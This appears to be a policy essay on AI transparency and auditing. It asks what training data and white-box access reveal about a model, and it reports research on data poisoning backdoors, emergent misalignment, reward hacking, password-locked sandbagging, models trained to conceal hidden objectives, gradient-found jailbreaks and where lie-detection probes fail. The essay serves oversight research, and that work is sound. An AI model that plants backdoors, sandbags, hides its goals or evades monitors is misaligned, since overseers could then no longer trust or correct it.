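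*A Meta-analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) combined studies of many kinds of food label. According to World Obesity's summary, people ate less fat and more vegetables when foods carried labels, but did not significantly change their intake of salt, saturated fat, fruit or whole grains. Manufacturers nevertheless cut the salt and artificial trans fat in their products. A later review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, found the trans fat effect only for labels that endorse healthier products, though it concluded that companies probably reformulate more when labels are mandatory. This evidence is mixed, but it suggests that disclosure can change a company's conduct even when most customers ignore it.

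### Decisions that a summary leaves out

Even an accurate, well-policed summary would list only what is in a dataset. Orr argues that outsiders also need to know why the material is there, because the reasons determine whose writing a developer includes and whose interests it protects. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages, but do not disclose how their crawlers find new pages or select which to copy first. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from established institutions.

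Even OpenAI's fairly full account of GPT-3 leaves out what kinds of writing the quality filter removed and whether anyone at the company objected.

Orr's view rests partly on interviews with dataset builders. In *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford found that these builders weighed the benefits of a larger dataset against its drawbacks, worked with limited resources, took shortcuts in compiling data and judging its quality, and were ambivalent about who should be responsible for the result. Documentation written afterwards tends to present all this as an orderly procedure, so readers cannot see where the builders might have chosen differently.

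Requiring developers to explain their decisions would not necessarily help. A company asked in 2026 why it made a choice in 2024 could invent a plausible reason, and no outsider could show that it had. Records from the time, such as crawler settings, filtering code and notes on rejected datasets, are much better evidence, but they are also what developers would least like competitors to read. Orr's criticism therefore supports letting inspectors see working records more than it supports making public summaries longer.

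### Whether better disclosure would answer the critics

Defenders of disclosure can accept nearly all of these criticisms and reply that they call for better laws. Several critics agree. Orr wants "meaningful transparency" about datasets, and Shen and colleagues end with advice on writing the rules. They say a law should have a clear objective and require the facts that serve it, in a common format. It should give one agency the money and powers to enforce it, and if it requires statements that nobody can check, it should also create a way to check them. Since ordinary users will not read long technical documents, the law should help journalists, academics and non-profits interpret them.

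Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, proposed in a statement for a US government advisory panel (*Policy Questions Blog 1*) that developers disclose at least which sources went into each dataset. It conceded that this would not be enough for full accountability but considered it necessary for other kinds of regulation to work.

Other critics reject attempts to improve disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". A year later, Ben-Shahar and Schneider urged policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response and what kind would help. In *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, Heinzerling (2014) doubted that further labelling rules would help, because the same shortage of resources, divided agencies and industry influence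 would undermine them too.

Ben-Shahar overstates the case against mandatory disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that he and Schneider ignore many situations in which it seems to work, and trans fat labelling seems to be one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence also comes mainly from borrowers, patients and shoppers, so it is a strong reason not to rely on ChatGPT's users to discipline OpenAI, but a much weaker reason not to give records to a competent regulator.

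Their warning that disclosure can displace stronger rules is harder to dismiss. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, and the state later passed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. SB 53 may substitute for stronger rules, or it may supply the evidence that a future legislature needs to pass a bill like SB 1047.

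## What training data tells a regulator about a model's abilities

A legislature could go much further than AB 2013 and give a regulator everything a developer used in training, including the full dataset and the ratings and tasks used in later training. The regulator could then identify some knowledge that the model probably lacks and trace some failures to their causes, but it would still not know what the model can do. In experiments since 2025, even experts have often failed to predict what a model would learn from data they could examine.

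### Removing hazardous text before training

The best evidence that training data shapes a model's abilities comes from experiments that remove some of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch with the same design but different data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model got an ordinary mixture of text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological weapons.

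The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. A small classifier then examined the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4 per cent in its final stage. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

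To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the choices side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

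The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing biology when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of it. They resisted more than ten times longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The main weakness of capability evaluations is that a failure proves little, but a model that still fails after someone has tried to teach it the subject very probably lacks the knowledge. Filtering records and test results together could therefore give a regulator some of the assurance that a failed test alone cannot.

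That assurance covers only what the model can answer without outside information. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so a model connected to a search engine could use facts that were missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find the passage too, which limits how much the model adds. But a model might help that person understand the passage or combine it with others, and a regulator couldn't tell how well from any list of training documents.

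In one failed experiment, the researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, expecting training on falsehoods to suppress the knowledge further. It did not, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the models picked up enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. The result surprised the researchers even though they had commissioned every document and knew what was in it.

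O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as using abusive language. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. If this distinction is right, training data is a better guide to the facts a model has learned than to how it will behave. The distinction is still a hypothesis, and the experiments used small models. A frontier model might deduce some of the missing facts from ordinary textbooks left in the data.

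Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their pre-training data for harmful content. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025, none had disclosed precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. A regulator could ask for these facts in confidence without asking for the dataset.

### Tracing answers to training text

A regulator with the training data could also work backwards to it from something the model wrote. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes all the training data for its OLMo models, has built a tool for doing this. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

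The tool is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a computer can find any phrase as a reader would find a word in a dictionary. When the model gives an answer, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance.

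In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the solution verbatim in data used later in its training, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Any student with a calculator can do that calculation. The hard part of the problem is realising that it helps, and the match doesn't show whether the model could do that with a new problem.

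Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an answer. Influence functions, another method, are meant to measure causes by estimating how much an answer depends on each training example, but they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. Failing to find a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code in which someone had renamed the variables. The tool did well on very short passages, but it did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match.

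Tracing is more useful when investigators already know what went wrong. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such mistakes to accidental patterns in the data used after pre-training. For example, if most questions phrased a certain way in that data contain an error, a model may learn to contradict anyone who uses that phrasing. The researchers built one tool to search for such failures and another to find the data behind them.

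The first tool needs only black-box access, and it found failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers demonstrated the second on Tülu 3, a model whose developers had released all the data from its later training. They could often link a failure to a simple cause, such as a broad idea being represented by only a narrow set of examples, and they removed data to check the link. This kind of access would be useful for investigating an accident, after someone has noticed a failure, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has to anticipate failures that nobody has noticed yet.

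### Training data with unexpected effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but adds that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad results. The data may be only part of the explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly, which an inspector could not learn from the fine-tuning data alone.

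Insecure code would at least make an inspector suspicious, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a case in which the training data looked meaningless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

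This result seems less worrying for regulators than it did at first. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with open weights and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. When they adjusted all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also faded when the student's instructions changed. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with about 9 per cent for an untrained model. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not investigate because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

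Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether experts can foresee such effects. They used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that looked more or less like ordinary training material but changed a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. One contained everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. They then gave machine learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause.

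In 63 per cent of trials, the 21 researchers whose answers counted named a behaviour that the data did cause. Guessing would have achieved 50 per cent, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. A leading OpenAI model achieved 86 per cent. Much of its advantage came from often answering that the data would make a model resist being shut down, which was true of two thirds of the datasets. On the harder task of naming the behaviour that the search had aimed for, the researchers were right 21 per cent of the time and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. Earlier in 2026, *From Data to Behavior* had concluded that neither people nor frontier models could effectively predict such effects. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for models.

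Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with hidden effects, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary training data has them. Each dataset had only about 150 examples, the effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. They also used LoRA throughout, and given Nief and colleagues' finding, it is unclear how many of the effects would occur with ordinary training.

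Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest, and that this was discovered after Anthropic had deployed it. Anthropic had full access to the data, a large staff who understood it and strong reasons to look for problems. A regulator with the same data would probably have missed the problem too.

Software may eventually be better than people at predicting a model's failings from its training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set more than 5,000 questions about how likely it is that training a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failing, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. They scored forecasters partly on how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the failing appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing would get this right half the time.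 Frontier models that only read a sample of the data scored between 48 and 65 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then built a system that scored 80 per cent. One model inspects the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model trained on it. A simple formula combines ratings based on that report with how common the failing usually is after training and how often the model showed it beforehand. The researchers also found that the choice of dataset mattered more to the outcome than the choice of model or failing. These results are the best evidence so far that training data contains information a regulator could use to predict behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest their approach would suit a system in which developers publish their data but not their weights. For now it works only on fine-tuning with about 1,000 examples, and it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. When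 they used its forecasts to remove harmful examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Nearly all of this research concerns tendencies, such as dishonesty, rather than abilities. The two differ, since a model may be able to write a computer virus but never be inclined to. In attempts so far, predicting abilities from data has been no easier than predicting tendencies. *TuneAhead* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, notes that existing measures of data quality generally don't predict how much a model will gain from a dataset. Developers usually find out by training the model and testing it.

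### A few documents among millions

A regulator who could not read all the training data would have to sample it, and a sample can miss the documents that matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much of the data an attacker would need to control to plant a hidden behaviour. They chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish whenever its input contains a certain phrase and otherwise works normally. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack.

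Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

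If all the documents in that model's training data were of similar length, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. To have a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would need to read nearly 1.9 million, so random sampling is almost useless for finding something this rare.

A computer could search the full dataset for oddities and find pages of gibberish fairly easily, but an attacker could plant a less conspicuous behaviour. Outside testing could also miss it, since a tester who never types the trigger phrase will never see the result. Souly and colleagues did not test frontier models, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar planted behaviour. Their work still shows that a summary of the main data sources, even with an accurate percentage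 for each, could leave out the few pages that changed how a model behaves.

### Abilities learned by trial and error

The difficulty is greater for reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the text is fixed before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a task and a way to mark attempts at it. The model produces its own attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more probable. Formally, training tries to increase the average mark,

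*J* = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the task, *y* is an attempt, *p* is the probability that the model makes that attempt, and *r* is the mark the attempt receives. The sum covers all possible attempts. Because *p* depends on the weights, which change throughout training, the text the model learns from does not exist until the model writes it. A regulator given every task and marking scheme would therefore still not have seen any of the model's attempts.

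The list of tasks also does not show what a model learned from them. Suppose a developer lets a model try each task 64 times. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts at a task, it has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which gives the training a success to reinforce. If it succeeds in only 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to 6 per cent, and the model will usually learn nothing from the task. Training on the same list could therefore produce a skilled model or an unskilled one, depending on how good the model was at the start.

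In an extreme case, a stage of training uses no outside data, so there is no dataset to list. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a method in which one model both invents tasks and solves them. The model earns rewards for solving tasks and for setting ones that are difficult but still learnable. Software checks that the tasks are valid and marks the answers. A regulator could learn from the software what kind of task the model had practised, but not how good it had become.

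The useful records from reinforcement learning are those of what the model did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes one way to examine them, using a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks. An earlier model summarised the transcripts and rated how surprising or worrying each one was, and researchers read the summaries and some of the original transcripts. In about 0.1 per cent of attempts, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy the marking software in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It also sometimes found the reference solution in leftover files instead of solving the problem.

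A regulator could learn a great deal from such transcripts and from a chart of the model's success rate on each kind of task. If the success rate on hacking tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent during training, the regulator would know the model had become good at hacking. But the success rate is a test result, even though the developer collected it during training. It belongs with evidence about capabilities, and a law that asked only for "training data" might not cover it. The same system card describes the model's data sources in a few lines: public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

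### Questions that the data can answer

The full dataset is direct evidence on questions about the data itself. The table compares four such questions with one about a model's abilities.

| Question | What the full dataset would show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use someone's medical records? | Whether they are in the data | Whether the model would repeat them |
| Did it use a particular novel? | Whether a copy is in the data | Whether using it was lawful |
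| Did it collect illegal images? | Whether known images are in the data | Whether the model can generate new ones |
| Had the model already seen the test questions? | Which questions are in the data | How much they raised the score |
| Can the model help someone make a pathogen? | Whether relevant text and tasks are in the data | Whether the model can do it |

The training data is the best source for answering the first four questions. Without access to it, an outsider can only attempt membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data. Liu and colleagues warn that their tracing tool could make it easier for anyone to find personal, copyrighted or toxic material in the data.

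Leaked test questions matter most to a regulator concerned with ability, because they make test scores misleading. Suppose a test has 200 questions and 60 of them were in the training data. A model that answers 95 per cent of those 60 correctly, and 50 per cent of the rest, scores 63.5 per cent overall. Someone with the data could search it for the questions, exclude the 60 and report the 50 per cent, which is a better guide to how the model would handle new problems. The search could miss reworded or translated questions. On a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers would make a model seem more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution.

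Testers can often avoid the problem of leaked questions without seeing any training data, by writing new questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 per cent for the previous version. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on the release, notes that the exam opened on 21 March 2026, after the cut-off date for the model's training data, which rules out leaked questions. A regulator relying on this argument needs to know only the cut-off date, provided that the date covers later training as well as pre-training. However, the developer supplies that date, and only the developer's records could confirm it.

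Training data can reveal other reasons to distrust a score. Murray and colleagues warn that a model may respond to superficial features of a question, such as mathematical formatting, which it has learned to associate with a certain kind of answer. Its score might then change if testers reworded the question. An evaluator who knew the formats used in training could write tests that avoided them, but would still need to run those tests.

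### An experiment that would settle the matter

Chen and colleagues suggest trying forecasting next on pre-training and reinforcement learning. A study could extend their method to abilities and cover both stages. A developer would hold back a finished model while four teams forecast which of several hundred tasks it could perform, including tasks in cybersecurity and biology. A baseline team would know only the model's training compute and the scores of earlier models. A data team would also have the complete training data and task lists. A testing team would have the baseline information and black-box access to the model for a fixed time, on a separate set of practice tasks. A combined team would have all of this.

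Evaluators would then test the model on the forecast tasks as thoroughly as they could, with large budgets and many attempts. They would score each team with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the team gave and *y* is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, but they need a baseline for comparison. In Chen and colleagues' test, the failing appeared in about 22 per cent of cases, so a forecaster who always answered 22 per cent would have scored about 0.17. Their system scored 0.134, a modest improvement.

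The organisers would need perhaps a dozen models, because if they used only one and it turned out stronger than expected, all the forecasts would be wrong in the same direction. Some models should be trained mainly on documents and others mainly by reinforcement learning. Without telling the forecasters, the organisers could remove hazardous text from the training data of a few models, a filtering step O'Brien and colleagues have used, and plant harmless hidden behaviours in others. The Allen Institute or another open developer could run a small version now. A version with frontier models would need the cooperation of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or a law requiring it.

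Comparing the data team with the baseline team would show whether training data helps a regulator learn anything about a model's abilities that could not be learned more easily in other ways. The comparison between the combined team and the testing team matters more for policy. If the two did equally well, a regulator worried about cyberattacks or pathogens could leave the dataset with the developer, and only those enforcing copyright, privacy and criminal law would need to see it. If the combined team predicted dangerous abilities that the testing team had missed, the case for requiring access to the data before the model's release would be strong. On present evidence, the data would probably help most in predicting factual knowledge and least in predicting skills learned by trial and error.

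## What access to a model's internals reveals that outside tests miss

An auditor with white-box access can read a model's activations, alter them, or train the model further. The main weakness of outside tests is that a model may fail a test it could have passed, and further training has so far done the most to fix this. Reading activations helps auditors recognise kinds of lies they have already studied, but helps much less with unfamiliar ones. White-box access adds almost nothing to some audits, such as checking whether a model treats two groups of people equally.

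### Reading, altering and retraining

The simplest way to read a model's activations is with a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons. When the network processes text about cats, its activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35). A researcher can score new text by multiplying each neuron's activation by its average for cat text and adding the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.665, which suggests the text is about cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.08.

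Real layers have thousands of activations, so a computer works out the multipliers from labelled examples. To detect dishonesty, for instance, it fits

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of multipliers, *b* a constant, and *p* the estimated probability that the model is being dishonest. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a lie detector this way in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They told models to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. Such a probe detects whatever separated its training examples, which may not be honesty.

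An auditor can also alter a model's activations while it is answering, a technique called steering. To try to make the model more candid, the auditor records its activations for honest and dishonest answers, subtracts the dishonest set from the honest set, and adds the difference to the activations in one of the model's layers.

The auditor can look for a hidden ability by training the model on one or more worked examples of a task. The model may improve a great deal if it already had the ability but wasn't showing it, and should improve only a little if it lacked the ability. O'Brien and colleagues used a much longer version of this test to check that their filtered models lacked knowledge of hazardous biology.

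### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for access to a model's internals. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. Testers can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but they can't prove that no such input exists.

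White-box access makes the search for bad inputs much more efficient. A computer can calculate how a small change to each number in the input would move the model towards a forbidden answer, and then make the changes that help most. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can sometimes get the same benefit by searching an open-weight model and trying the results on closed ones, which is how researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

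Casper and colleagues also hoped that internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. Comparing its answers to conservative and liberal users can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's activations, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. The logic is sound, but auditors will rarely be able to use it. A capable model almost certainly represents a user's stated politics in its activations, and finding this doesn't show that it affects the answers. If a classifier finds nothing, the classifier may simply be a bad one.

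Google made the opposite case in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider black-box access the necessary minimum, because it shows how a system will behave in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger access, but they leave open which audits need more. Casper and colleagues surveyed existing methods but did not measure how much any of them would improve an audit. Later researchers have tried to measure this.

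### Games with planted secrets

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that teams succeeded through access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only query the model failed.

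This supports Casper and colleagues, but less strongly than it seems to. Because the successful auditors had the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. A single team's failure could also be due to bad luck or lack of skill. Some of the methods Marks and colleagues used don't involve activations. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information the model has learned to conceal only when answering as an assistant. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but a developer could allow it without revealing any weights.

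Taylor and Black's game, which the AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, concerned sandbagging and was much harder. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their ability. Cedar had 70 billion weights but imitated a model with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had the usual indentation. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

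The auditors, known as the blue team, had the models' weights and 160 hours to work. In the first phase they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. One of the honest models was a copy of a small model they already knew to be harmless, padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors had expected a more capable model and found its mistakes suspicious.

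The probe for lies had given Cedar high scores on many tests. But it also reacted to double negatives in the honest model, so the auditors had no reliable way to tell its useful results from false alarms, and they didn't trust it enough to let it outweigh their other evidence.

In the second phase the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example of a task restored its full performance on that task, and the team correctly changed its verdict. Its total rose to only two correct verdicts out of five, partly because it ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training can overstate how much a model was holding back. Training sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by ten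 points on difficult science questions.

These false alarms matter less to a regulator than to someone trying to catch a deceptive model, because a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do, whether or not it was hiding the ability. Training on one example revealed the hidden ability in both Cedar and Oak, but prompting did not do so reliably. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model also fails after such training.

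Fine-tuning a model to reveal hidden abilities has limits. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. The method also requires a correct worked example, which is easy to supply for a hacking exercise but difficult and perhaps dangerous for a task related to biological weapons. But auditors can use it without seeing the model's weights. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its own servers, and a developer could offer auditors the same service for an unreleased model.

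### Prompting against white-box tools

Auditing games with human players are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each model not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

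With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write varied opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. The success rate was 53.2 per cent when the audited model was made to write users' messages, again with help from a second model, and 51.6 per cent when the beginning of its reply was written for it.

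The white-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty was the least successful tool, at 22.3 per cent overall. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

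In one case, a white-box tool helped but was not necessary. A model had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws, and the agent discovered this through conversation in only one of 16 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that people can more easily interpret. Some components concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

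These results count against the idea that white-box access automatically makes an audit better, but they do not show that skilled people would gain as little from it as the agent did. The agent often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. On another model, for example, the autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed that the model was faking solutions to impossible problems. The tests also favoured prompting, because all the planted behaviours appeared in the models' answers under the right conditions. An auditor would find it much harder to provoke a behaviour that depended on an obscure password.

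### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor who lacks access to a model can make up for it with other resources. In experiments published in November 2026, they varied together how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the auditor's probe, which they used as a measure of computing power. Access ranged from the model's answers alone, through the probabilities behind them, to the activations of the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back.

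One task was to measure unfairness, defined as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and had the probe estimate each gap. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries also helped considerably, as long as the probe was large enough to use them.

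A gap in approval rates between groups is a property of a model's outputs, so auditors can measure it by querying the model. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another. An auditor who compares approval rates after 50 queries per group will have a standard error of about ten percentage points, two-thirds the size of the gap. With 5,000 queries per group, the error falls to about one point. As Casper and colleagues would object, a system can pass a statistical test and still reason in a biased way. But a law about unequal outcomes requires auditors to measure outcomes, and they need many queries for that far more than they need the weights.

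Access mattered much more in the next task, catching a developer who cheats. The simulated developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could also see the raw number behind each prediction, and by roughly another 0.11 when the activations of all three hidden layers were added. The layer nearest the input contributed almost half of that last gain, probably because it retained the most information about which input the model had really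 received. A real developer could try to fake the activations too, but that would be harder than faking a single answer.

The last task was the only one to use large language models. Goyal and colleagues took transcripts from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench, in which users asked four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion weights whether various statements were true. They replayed each transcript through the model that had produced it to record the activations. In some transcripts, the model had been told to deceive the user, and its reply counted as a lie if it wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the probe's average AUROC.

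| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor who saw one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than an auditor who saw 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this task, a developer could therefore give an auditor nearly all the benefit of white-box access by revealing the activations of a single layer. But the benefit varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the replies, and its score on Mistral's model kept improving as the auditor saw deeper layers. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too little access for another.

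Even a probe that scores 0.98 can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, among 100,000 replies it would flag 90 lies and about 5,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not for penalising a developer.

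The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested them on other transcripts from Liars' Bench, in which models denied knowing the answer to a harmful question, changed their answer when a user seemed to have harmful intentions, or made false claims about themselves. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 for two of the models, no better than guessing. Training the probes on more transcripts often made these results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason.

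For a regulator worried about deception by frontier models, 0.67 is the more relevant figure. Nobody has thousands of labelled examples of a frontier model deceiving people on its own initiative, so auditors would have to train their probes on staged lies, and there is little evidence so far that such probes work on real ones. The experiments don't rule out better methods, since another detector might get more information from the same activations. They also didn't test retraining, the method that worked best in Taylor and Black's game.

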